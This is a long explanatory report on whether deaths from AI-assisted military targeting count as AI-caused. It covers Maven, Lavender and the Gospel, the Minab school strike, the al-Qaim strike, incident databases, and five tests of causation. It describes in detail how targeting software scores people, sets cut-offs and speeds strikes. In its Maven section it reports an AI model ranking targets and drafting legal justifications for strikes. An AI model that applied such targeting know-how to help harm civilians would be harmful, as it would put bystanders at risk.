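# Whether deaths from AI-assisted military targeting count as AI-caused deaths

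## The systems, the counts and the five tests

AI-assisted targeting uses artificial intelligence to find, rank or recommend targets in war, with a person approving the strike. Israel has used it in Gaza, and the United States in Iraq and Iran. In Ukraine, software steers some drones over the last stretch to their targets. People have died in all of these campaigns, but whether their deaths count as deaths from AI depends on who is counting and what rule they use. The rules now in use lead to opposite conclusions about the same event.

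On 28 February 2026, an American missile strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of harms from AI, labels the strike an "AI Incident" on the ground that software sped up and informed the decisions, even though people made the final ones. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492*, the entry on the same strike in another register, lists the main cause as "AI" and the intent as "unintentional". Software produced both judgements from press reports. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) about the military's preliminary inquiry thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and pointed to a common kind of human error. The strike would not count under a forecasting question about killings by an AI acting without human approval.

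### From intelligence to strike

Armed forces divide the path to a strike in different ways. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *What is the kill chain*, lists six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. American joint commands use the same six, according to the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*, while the US Army uses its own shorter cycle. Each cycle essentially consists of finding a possible target, identifying it, approving the strike, attacking and assessing the result.

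Finding targets is hard mostly because drones, satellites and intercepted calls yield far more material than analysts can look at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a satellite company's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. AI sifts the material first. In Maven Smart System, the American targeting software that Palantir builds, computer-vision models pick out possible targets in live video and put a yellow box around each one.

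Identifying a target means deciding what a detected object is or who a person is. A model typically returns a probability, and somebody has to choose how high it must be to accept the identification. Noah Sylvia, in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, points out that a high threshold lowers the risk of killing civilians by mistake, while a low one could make a whole campaign effectively indiscriminate. Some systems, reportedly including Israel's Lavender, nominate people as targets by comparing their habits with those of known suspects.

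Before a commander decides whether to approve a strike, planners choose a weapon and a time, estimate how many bystanders will die and take legal advice. Maven can propose available aircraft or missiles and rank them by distance, fuel and time to strike, and the user can order the attack from the same screen. How much checking people do depends heavily on the kind of target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the American routine for "deliberate" targets, which planners select in advance. Military lawyers scrutinise the list of these targets, and reviewers look at each one again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. "Dynamic" targets are identified and attacked in real time, which leaves far less time for these checks.

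The attack comes next. If the weapon is an ordinary bomb or missile, the targeting software has usually done its part by then. In some drones and all autonomous weapons, the software is still choosing or following a target. Analysts then assess the damage, and AI can help them compare images from before and after. Sylvia points out that a model that never receives the results of this assessment will keep repeating its errors. This is also the natural time for a military to record what part the software played, and anyone who later wants to count deaths depends on that record.

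Speed matters in all five steps. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a team of 20 using Maven matched work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. CSET also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance from March 2026: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Much of the dispute over counting arises because these statements can both be true.

### Decision support, terminal guidance and autonomous weapons

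A decision-support system, such as Maven, is software that informs or recommends but does not itself fire. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. Such a weapon need not contain any AI, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Some classifications of autonomous weapons include landmines.

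An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter will attack the civilian unless something stops it. Blanchard and Bruun note that when a decision-support system makes the same error, nobody dies until a person believes the output and acts on it. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told the military news site Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is whether AI supports the chain of decisions or controls it.

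That distinction is less firm than it sounds, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) gives the standard example. In 1988 the combat system of the warship USS Vincennes displayed an Iranian passenger plane under the icon of a fighter jet. The crew shot it down, killing 290 people, even though they had data that did not match a fighter jet, including the aircraft's size. The crew made the decision, but the wrong icon helped cause it. The IAPS policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* warns of the same pattern with newer systems, where a human "remains formally in control" and the target is still the wrong one.

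Terminal guidance falls between decision support and weapons that run a whole engagement alone. A person has usually chosen the target, and software steers the drone over the last stretch, often because jamming has cut the radio link to the pilot. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) calls this "last mile targeting" and treats it separately from the other two. The paper argues more broadly that a criticism of one kind of military AI does not always apply to another. The same is true of counting rules. A rule that covers only autonomous weapons leaves out every death in which software only recommended the target.

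The hardware also does not always determine which kind of system was used. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun use it to show that the category can depend on settings and orders. Someone who reads only that a Patriot fired therefore cannot know whether a person decided to fire it.

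### Who counts, and what

An incident database is a public collection of reported harms in which an AI system is said to be involved. Of the two main ones, the AI Incident Database takes submissions and asks people to send in an event even when they doubt that it qualifies. The other is the OECD's monitor, which, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The grouping is imperfect, and a separate entry, the OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), also covers the school strike, so anyone adding up deaths entry by entry could count the same children twice.

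Casualty recorders such as Airwars, a British non-profit organisation, and the United Nations human rights office document who died in a war, where, when and in what kind of attack. They include deaths whether or not a computer had any part in them, so their totals alone cannot show how many deaths involved AI.

A third way of counting comes from forecasting questions, which ask whether a stated event will happen by a given date. Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules for settling whether the answer is yes or no. The forecasting site Metaculus had a question on whether an autonomous assassination would occur by 2025. It resolved "no" in January 2025, although, as the charity Founders Pledge notes, armed drones with some autonomy were by then regularly used in the war in Ukraine. Many questions also set a threshold, the number of deaths or amount of damage that an event must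 reach to count. The threshold may apply to one event or to a running total. Ten strikes that kill 150 people each would pass a threshold of 1,000 deaths only if the rules allow adding them together.

Much of the interest in such thresholds comes from people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Nobody could learn from a disaster of that size afterwards, so they look for earlier, smaller ones that might move governments to act in time, which they call warning shots. The reference entry *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term in AI safety writing to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, calls the idea a fantasy of easy, free support, and *Will there be warning shots?* argues that any clear disaster would almost have to come from a much less capable AI than the kind it warns about. *Warning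 Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) gives conditions for such an event to work. One is that people perceive AI as the cause, whether or not it was, so for this purpose a death matters according to how the public explains it. Another is that people turn against further AI development. The essay rates military command systems poorly on that condition, because the armed forces that use them see a large gain and want more.

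### Five tests of causation

An invented case shows how far the possible rules diverge. A courier company uses a navigation app that plans routes with AI. One night the app sends a courier off the main road and down a farm track that crosses a flooded stream. The courier sees the water, trusts the route, drives in and drowns. The council had removed the warning sign for repair, and the coroner names the missing sign as the main cause.

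| Test | When a death counts | The courier's death |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement | An AI system took part in the chain of events that led to it | Counts: the app chose the track |
| But-for | It would not have happened without the AI | Counts: the courier would have stayed on the main road |
| Autonomy | Only if the AI acted without a meaningful human decision | Does not count: the courier saw the water and drove on |
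| Unintended harm | Only if the system did something its operators did not intend | Counts: the company wanted a short route, not a flooded one |
| Primary cause | Only if a credible authority names the AI as a main cause | Does not count: the coroner named the sign |

Changing the story slightly changes which tests the death passes. If the courier took that track every night anyway, the death fails the but-for test, even though the app was just as involved. If a murderer instead uses the app to find a victim's house, the death fails the unintended-harm test, however much the killer relied on the app, because the app did what its user wanted. Much of the killing in war resembles the murderer's case, because a drone that hits the soldier its crew sent it to hit has done what the crew intended.

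The tests also need different evidence. The involvement test requires only evidence that the software was in use, so it is the easiest to pass and the least informative. The but-for test needs a judgement about what people would have done without the software, which in war can be easier to make about a campaign than about a single strike. If software lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, an army can attack targets it would otherwise never have reached, yet it may be impossible to say which of the dead would have lived. The autonomy test depends on how "meaningful" is defined, because formally a person has made a decision whether they studied the evidence or clicked "approve" after a few seconds. The primary-cause test can fail because no authority has investigated, or because an authority has kept its findings secret.

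### Cause, blame and lawfulness

Whether AI caused a death, who is to blame for it, and whether the attack was lawful are separate questions, though public argument constantly confuses them. Albergotti's headline, that humans and not AI are to blame, reads like an answer about cause, but people can be entirely to blame for a death to which software contributed. Sylvia gives a detailed account of how models can introduce errors, then concludes, without contradiction, that failures of accuracy in targeting "must be blamed solely on human choices". An inquiry also need not choose between human and software causes. According to the legal site Just Security, investigators of the Minab strike were considering human failure, an AI-assisted system, or some combination.

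Whether a strike was lawful is also a separate question. Crootof, a law professor, explains that nobody is criminally liable for a war crime unless someone acted wilfully, and that many accidents in war therefore leave victims without a remedy. A mistaken strike can thus be AI-caused and blameworthy without being a war crime. What the software did also doesn't rule out a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the school strike was a war crime, and that a Pentagon inquiry into how it happened is still unpublished.

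The laws of war generally permit attacks on enemy soldiers and forbid attacks aimed at civilians, but that difference concerns lawfulness, not whether AI caused the death. When an autonomous drone kills a soldier, the death passes the autonomy test as easily as a civilian's would. Some counts include only civilians, and in a war where drones mostly kill soldiers, they will miss most of the deaths.

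## Gaza: the Lavender and Gospel target lists

Much of what the public knows about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Six who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for *‘Lavender’*, published in April 2024 by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. They described a program, Lavender, that at its peak listed 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The two outlets had earlier interviewed seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence for +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), about the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that recommends buildings to bomb.

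The Guardian's *'The machine did it coldly'* (2024) relied on accounts from the same six officers, which the newspaper received before publication, so it does not independently confirm them. People who had prepared targets in Israel's earlier wars also told the newspaper that officers used to discuss each decision to mark a person for killing, and that a legal adviser then signed it off. The newspaper showed the reported limits on civilian deaths to lawyers, including one at the US State Department who had never heard of an army accepting 15 civilian deaths for one low-ranking fighter.

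According to the officers, the army needed automation because its policy changed. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel, the army decided that it could kill any member of Hamas's armed wing at home, whatever his rank. In earlier wars it had reserved such attacks for senior commanders, a few dozen names that analysts could check by hand. The new policy added tens of thousands of junior fighters, too many to check this way, and Israel had not tracked most of them before the war.

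### From surveillance data to a strike

Lavender uses data that Israel collects through mass surveillance on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. It learned which characteristics they shared, then looked for those characteristics in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples for a "target machine" of this kind, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

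Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred from a February 2023 lecture by the unit's head of AI that the method was probably positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, the training data contain some people whom intelligence staff have labelled as militants and many more with no label. No one is labelled as a civilian, so the program can measure how closely a person resembles a militant but has no confirmed examples of innocent people with the same habits. The militant label may also have been applied too loosely. An officer who had worked with Lavender's data team said that the examples included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. He thought this made the program more likely to pick out civilians whose phone use looked similar.

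Lavender gives nearly every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Officers choose the cut-off above which a person becomes a potential target. One officer recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and said the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough high-scoring names. When the definition of a Hamas operative was broad, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. The length of the list therefore varied with the cut-off and the definition, and it reached 37,000 names at the loosest setting the officers described.

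For about the first two weeks of the war, analysts used Lavender only as an aid. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. Because of that result, the officers said, the army let them adopt the lists wholesale, without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the program had picked someone. They still spent about 20 seconds checking that each target was a man, because the armed groups have no women and a woman on the list was probably a mistake. One senior officer did dozens of these checks a day and felt that he contributed nothing to them beyond "a stamp of approval".

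The check only tested whether the target was a man, so it could not catch what the same officer considered the most common error. A Hamas member might have given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the program would then flag the wrong person.

The Israeli military used another tool, "Where's Daddy?", to decide when to strike. It tracked the phones of marked people and alerted an officer when one of them entered a particular place, often the family home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm any other technical details. It warned that phone location data is too imprecise to prove that someone is in a particular place. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the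 number of attacks had fallen. On several occasions, the army bombed a house when the target was not inside because nobody had verified his location in real time.

The army mostly used unguided bombs against junior targets, which bring down a whole house on the people in it. Guided bombs were in short supply, and one officer said the army did not want to waste them on "unimportant people". The main remaining check was whether the strike would probably kill more civilians than the army permitted. Software estimated how many were in the house, but the estimates were inaccurate, according to +972 Magazine. In the first weeks, the limit for each junior militant was 15 civilians according to one officer and 20 according to another. It later fell to five for a time, which made it hard to attack a man whose whole family was at home, and then rose again. The army several times accepted more than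 100 civilian deaths in strikes on senior commanders.

### The Gospel

The Gospel lists buildings rather than people. Its recommended bombing targets include the private homes of suspected militants. One source told +972 Magazine that it processes more surveillance material than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could. A person looks at each target before the attack, but a former officer said this need not take long.

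Less is public about how the Gospel works. Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses the same learning method as Lavender. *Expedient or Reckless?*, by the war crimes researcher Elliott, plausibly suggests that if satellite images, phone data and informants' reports about one militant repeatedly point to the same address, the software flags it. In Gaza, that address would often be his family's home. Lavender and the Gospel can thus lead to the same house in different ways.

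The Israeli army has publicly acknowledged using the Gospel. In November 2023 its spokesperson said the system produced targets "at a fast pace", and a senior intelligence official said the resulting strikes did great damage to the enemy and little harm to non-combatants.

The officers listed four kinds of target: homes, ordinary military sites, tunnels, and what the army calls "power targets", such as residential towers, banks and universities. Officers told +972 Magazine that the army bombs power targets mainly to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. In the first five days of the war, power targets made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets that Israel struck. Finding a tower block doesn't require machine learning. One officer described being asked to look for high-rises with half a floor that could be linked to Hamas, which suggests that many of these buildings became targets because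 of army policy, whatever software the army used to list them.

### What 90 per cent accuracy can show

If the sample's 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list at its longest, when it had 37,000 people on it, Lavender would have listed 3,700 people wrongly. This is not a death toll, because nobody has published how many of the people on the list the army attacked.

The figure of 3,700 is unreliable even as an estimate of wrong listings. If the sample contained 300 names, chance alone could produce a result of 90 per cent accuracy when the true error rate was from about 7 to 13 per cent, or 2,600 to 4,800 people. A bigger problem is that lowering the cut-off to get more names normally brings in a larger share of mistakes. "Affiliated" is also a vague standard. One of the officers wondered whether it covered someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or who had left years ago.

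The length of the list is a reason to doubt the 90 per cent accuracy figure. The Guardian cites pre-war American and Israeli estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members in Hamas's armed wing, but 90 per cent of the 37,000 people listed is 33,300. The list included members of Islamic Jihad, who may account for the difference. The estimates may also have been too low, or the list at its longest may have been less accurate than the sample.

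To estimate deaths from the wrong listings, we would also need to know how many of these people the army attacked, how many were at home, and how many others died with them. The total could be lower than 3,700 if the army never attacked most of them, or much higher, since a bomb meant for one wrongly listed man could kill his whole family. The error rate also leaves out the neighbours and children who died when the army bombed a man whom Lavender had identified correctly.

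Multiplying the number of targets on the list by the civilian deaths permitted for each also fails as an estimate of deaths. Fifteen for each of 37,000 targets would be 555,000 civilians, more than seven times the number of people killed by any means in the war. The limits were maximums, and actual deaths could be far lower. According to one officer, the army accepted about 300 civilian deaths to kill the Hamas commander Ayman Nofal in October 2023. A resident of the refugee camp it bombed recalled rescuers pulling out around 50 bodies on the first day, though they dug for five days.

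### The Israeli military's reply

The military rejects most of the officers' account. In a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denies using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, which gives analysts up-to-date information on members of armed groups. It says that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the further restrictions in the army's directives.

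The military also denied setting a permitted number of civilian deaths for each category of target. It said commanders weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm, using the information they have beforehand, and do not attack if the harm would be excessive. It called unguided bombs standard weaponry and said pilots drop them using onboard systems that calculate the release point. It also said that a clear majority of its munitions were guided. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields by fighting from homes, hospitals and schools. It "outright" rejected the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

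The army has since kept to this position. In a longer account from June 2024, updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes its data tools as a way to make intelligence analysis more precise. In a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, the army said the tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm, and an intelligence official said an officer must sign off on any recommendation.

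Some of the army's account fits what the officers said. Both say that a person approved each strike. A database can contain scores, and a hurried officer can treat a name in it as confirmed when it is officially unconfirmed. The claims about bombs are also compatible. The officers said only that the unguided bombs were used on junior targets, and CNN reported an American intelligence estimate that about 45 per cent of the air force's munitions in Gaza were unguided, so most would have been guided. Elliott suggests that the army was describing how its process is meant to work, while the officers were describing how people used the tools in the first weeks. He points out that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second check.

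Other contradictions are harder to resolve. Commanders cannot have both weighed civilian harm separately for each target and applied one fixed number to every junior militant. Nor can the army have required independent verification of each name while allowing officers to skip it. The army's denial that any system predicts who is a militant is especially hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture, in which the speaker described a tool "for finding new terrorists" and explained that his staff rank the results and set a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology. The speaker also insisted, as the army does, that people make the final decisions.

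The reliability of the six anonymous officers is open to question. Cox, a former military lawyer, warned in a comment under Elliott's article that such sources may be biased or poorly informed. Cox also argued that armies cannot always have a lawyer review every target, and that the known facts are consistent with an army using technology to spare civilians. Noah Sylvia of RUSI thinks outsiders cannot settle the matter without full access to the systems, but he finds that the large number of targets supports the claim that people did not analyse each one thoroughly.

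The lecture and the book support the existence of a scoring tool even without the six officers' testimony, and sources in the earlier Gospel investigation independently described fixed levels of permitted civilian deaths. The evidence for the 20-second check is weaker because it depends much more heavily on the six officers, though they were describing their own conduct and not all of them were critics of the system. One said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

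### What the software did and what commanders chose

According to the officers, Lavender scored people, the Gospel suggested buildings, the tracking tool sent alerts, and other software estimated how many people were in a house. Commanders decided that junior militants were worth killing at home. They also decided how little checking to require, which bombs to use, and how many civilian deaths to allow.

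Israel made some of these choices before it had the software. In 2014 its bombing of family homes killed 606 members of those families, about a quarter of all the civilians killed in that war. The army set up its AI-based target centre in 2019. Some of the deadliest strikes that the officers described in 2023 were attempts to kill men like Nofal, a senior commander whom Israeli intelligence was unlikely to need a scoring program to find. Deaths in such strikes are among the weakest candidates for AI-caused deaths, even though the army permitted the most civilian deaths in them.

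For junior militants, the software and the decisions are harder to separate. A policy of killing tens of thousands of junior fighters at home was practical only if something could produce their names and addresses. The army preferred to attack at home partly because its surveillance systems could link almost everyone to a house. "The system is built to look for them in these situations", one officer said. A long list also made each target matter less. Another officer said that if a strike fell through, he moved on immediately because another 36,000 people were always waiting. Fixed limits on civilian deaths let the army get through the list faster by replacing individual assessments. An expert told the Washington Post that looser limits on civilian deaths, combined with faster and possibly inaccurate software, lead to more deaths.

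### Whether AI ended a shortage of targets

Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks of the 2014 campaign and ten days of the 2021 campaign. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the army created a targeting directorate to solve this problem by building a bank of targets before a war began. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 its new AI-assisted "machine" produced 100 in a day.

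If a shortage of targets had been limiting the bombing, the software could have raised the death toll even if every name on its lists was correct. +972 Magazine collected target numbers that allow a rough comparison.

| Campaign | Length | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 days | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 days | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 days | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
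| 2021 | 11 days | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, start of the war | 35 days | 15,000 | 429 |

In 2023 the army struck two to four times as many targets a day as in the earlier campaigns. But by Kochavi's account, the machine was already in use in 2021. That year the army struck fewer targets a day than in 2008 or 2012, and the intelligence sources said it still ran short of targets. Much of the change between 2021 and 2023 was in policy. The army now wanted to destroy Hamas, attacked its most junior members at home, accepted more civilian deaths and bombed some towers without first evacuating them.

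Kochavi's contrast between 50 targets a year and 100 a day is also less informative than it sounds, because at 50 a year the army would have needed more than a century to find the targets it struck in 2014. He was presumably talking about quiet years or a particular kind of target.

The bombing was fastest in the first days of the war, before the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. Elliott cites army announcements of 800 targets struck in the first 20 hours and 3,600 in the first 100, or 36 an hour. The army's figure of 2,687 for the first five days is lower, but that is still 537 a day, well above the average for the five weeks. These early targets probably came largely from the existing bank, which the Gospel may have helped to fill. As this bank ran down, according to RUSI, the army apparently turned more to targets that it found and struck in real time. Lavender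 therefore better explains how the bombing of homes could continue than how it began. More strikes presumably killed people whom a slower campaign would have spared, but these figures are for targets, not deaths.

### The death toll, and why AI has no share in it

Israel's war in Gaza had killed 74,812 people by 5 December 2026, including 1,739 since the ceasefire of October 2025, according to medical sources in the territory cited in *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026) by WAFA, the Palestinian news agency. Thousands of bodies remained under the rubble or on the roads. AP's *More than 1,000 people have been killed in Gaza during ceasefire* (2026) notes that the Gaza Health Ministry keeps detailed records that the international community generally considers reliable, but the ministry does not separate civilians from fighters. WAFA's *Medical sources*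 (2026), an October report, says that children, women and the elderly made up the largest share of casualties.

A hospital can record that a woman died when a bomb destroyed her house, but it cannot know whether Lavender had listed her husband, the Gospel had recommended the building, or an analyst had found the address in an old file. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used its tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The AI Incident Database groups press reports about Lavender and the Gospel under a single entry instead of having an entry for each strike.

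The army is unlikely to publish a count of people who died because of Lavender, since it denies that the system identifies militants. It may not be able to make a complete count either. RUSI draws attention to +972's claim that the army stopped assessing the damage after strikes on junior militants. If that is true, nobody systematically checked whether the target had died or who had died with him.

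Citing the officers, +972 Magazine reports that thousands of Palestinians, most of them women, children or others not involved in the fighting, died because of the program's decisions. It gives no exact count. The officers had first-hand knowledge, but there is no public list of strikes to check their estimate against.

The officers do not agree on how long the practice lasted, either. One said the massive bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, so most of it would have been over by the time the army approved Lavender's lists for general use. Another said that everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking tools a few weeks into the war. If the practice had ended by the truce of late November 2023, its victims would all be among the roughly 15,000 people who had died by then, about a fifth of the present total.

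United Nations figures for the first month do not show how many people died in the attacks on houses that the officers described. More than half of the dead, 6,120 people, belonged to 1,340 families, and many of those families died together at home. This fits the officers' description, but homes also collapsed when the army bombed tunnels beneath them, and whole families died in tower blocks that it attacked as power targets.

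Later investigations have added detail but have not established how many deaths are linked to AI targeting. Sylvia's 2025 overview for the European Institute of the Mediterranean (IEMed) traces the first combat use of Fire Factory, another planning tool, to operations against Gaza in 2021. The overview still cites the press investigations of 2023 and 2024 for the existence of the Gospel and Lavender. *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a later investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, found that the army had tried to kill Hamas commanders underground without knowing exactly where they were. Bunker-buster bombs release gases that can suffocate people in a tunnel even if the blast does not destroy it, so the army did not need a direct hit. Guy Hazoot, a reserve brigadier general, described the method on the record, although an army spokesperson had denied in January 2024 that the army had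 ever used the by-products of bombs to harm targets. Deaths from this method can be explained without AI, and the Health Ministry's total does not distinguish them from deaths in houses that Lavender helped select.

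## Iraq, February 2024: a death with no record of whether AI was used

The American military accepts that it killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in an air strike on the Iraqi town of al-Qaim in February 2024, but says it cannot tell whether AI helped to find the target. In Gaza, nobody outside the Israeli army can match Lavender's list to individual deaths among tens of thousands. Al-Rawi's case should be much easier to settle, since the victim has a name and the military has investigated the strike.

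### Two systems called Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts sort through drone video. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, a 2025 article on machine-made intelligence, the military was using the software in operations by early 2018, and the project later grew into two systems. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, runs NGA Maven, which uses computer vision to detect objects in images and video. The Pentagon's AI office runs the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which combines these detections with radar signals, intercepted communications and other data. People often call both systems "Maven", so a claim that Maven was used in a strike can mean that software spotted the target, that officers planned the attack with Palantir's software, or both.

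NGA Maven learns from examples that people have labelled. An analyst marks an object in an image and records what it is in a form the model can use. NGA officials told Breaking Defense (2024) that this labelling is a key to making Maven work.

Al-Rawi died months before the language model Claude was added to the Maven Smart System, so if AI had a part in his death, it was probably by recognising an object in an image. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) dates the addition of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, to late 2024. Officers could then ask for lists of a particular kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system could go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. According to Air Force Times, Claude also drafted legal justifications for strikes.

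Both systems are attractive mainly because they are fast. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". Airwars quotes him in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), the fullest investigation of al-Rawi's death. The 20 people who reportedly matched the work of 2,000 were based at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, at the army formation that Airwars connects with the February 2024 strikes. If 20 people divided 1,000 decisions an hour among themselves, each would have 72 seconds to review a decision. Whitworth did not say that any team works this way, and many of the decisions would be to ignore something harmless.

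The best-known accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Airwars applies the lower figure to deserts like the one in western Iraq, where the weather can abruptly change how the ground looks. A single percentage does not show which mistakes the software made, and mistaking a lorry for a rocket launcher is far more dangerous to civilians than missing a launcher. Both systems have changed since 2024.

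More recent evidence concerns deaths rather than object recognition. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early military AI in Somalia, found that harm to civilians increased after the software arrived, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The increase alone does not show that the software was responsible, because commanders could also have changed how often they attacked and whom.

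### The strike on al-Qaim

On 28 January 2024 a drone attack on an American base in Jordan killed three US service members. The United States blamed Iran-backed militias. On the night of 2 February it struck more than 85 targets at seven sites in Iraq and Syria, dropping more than 125 precision munitions in about half an hour.

Al-Rawi lived on a quiet street in al-Qaim, near the Syrian border. He heard the noise and went outside, according to *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), The Independent's account of its joint investigation with Airwars. A missile destroyed a parked car a few metres from him. His brother Anmar identified the remains, which took the family two days to collect.

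The Iraqi government said that 16 people had died, including civilians. Airwars recorded reports of up to three civilian deaths. Most local sources called al-Rawi a civilian, but one social media post listed him among the dead of a militia brigade, so Airwars included him only in its maximum estimate. The American military later accepted that he was a civilian.

Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg News (*US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*) that machine learning had helped narrow down the targets for the strikes of 2 February. She said that Maven helped find possible targets but did not verify or fire at them, and that a person checked every step that involved AI. In exercises the year before, Central Command had also tried software that recommended weapons and an order of attack, but the software had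 often done worse than people.

Moore was describing the whole operation, so her account would be true whether the software found every target or found a few and analysts already knew about the rest.

The military took most of a year to admit that it had killed any civilians that night. It first did so on 31 December, in the *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024) of CJTF-OIR, the US-led task force against Islamic State. The report gave a single figure of two civilian deaths for al-Qaim and a site in Syria combined, and Airwars pointed out that readers could not tell in which country the deaths had occurred. A letter of condolence to al-Rawi's family followed, dated 29 January 2025. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025), released that July, lists one man killed at al-Qaim and does not account for the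 second death.

When Airwars and The Independent asked in 2026 whether AI had been the source of the error, a Central Command spokesperson replied that there had been a comprehensive internal investigation and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". But the spokesperson added, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described. The spokesperson also said the investigation had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in their estimate of the harm to bystanders.

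Both answers can be true. If a file has no entry for AI, an investigator will find no indication of AI in it, whether or not software found the target. The first answer is therefore very weak evidence that people found the target without software.

The second answer is stranger because, according to the military's own reports, the strike took place in al-Qaim on the night of the operation. One possible explanation is that the car was not on the list Moore had in mind. An unnamed American official told the news site Arabi21 that aircraft had also attacked a few "dynamic targets" that appeared as the mission began, and the car may have been one of them. Neither the letter to the family nor the report to Congress identifies the intended target.

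Some later accounts leave out the uncertainty. Prospect wrote that Airwars had "confirmed" that the strike used AI targeting, although Airwars put a question mark in its own headline.

### Why the record is missing

Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the American military's civilian-harm assessments, including those released to The New York Times in 2022. The assessments are mainly meant to determine whether a strike harmed civilians, and Airwars found that they do not examine the technology used to choose the target. The al-Qaim assessment seems typical. According to the report to Congress, it drew on intelligence reports, imagery, public reporting and information from Iraq's foreign ministry. The unit involved did not visit the site or interview witnesses.

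The rules do not ask for more. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), its instruction on civilian harm, sets out the minimum data that commands must try to keep on each case:

- the date, place and type of operation
- details such as the munitions, a description of the target, and whether the targeting was deliberate or dynamic
- the units and aircraft or other platforms that took part
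- the findings, including the number of dead and injured, and any lessons learned

The instruction's list of the minimum that commands must record has no entry for AI or for how anyone found the target. Commands may record more, and the instruction also directs them to "identify and document the causes of civilian harm", which could easily include a false detection. But they don't have to note that software was used.

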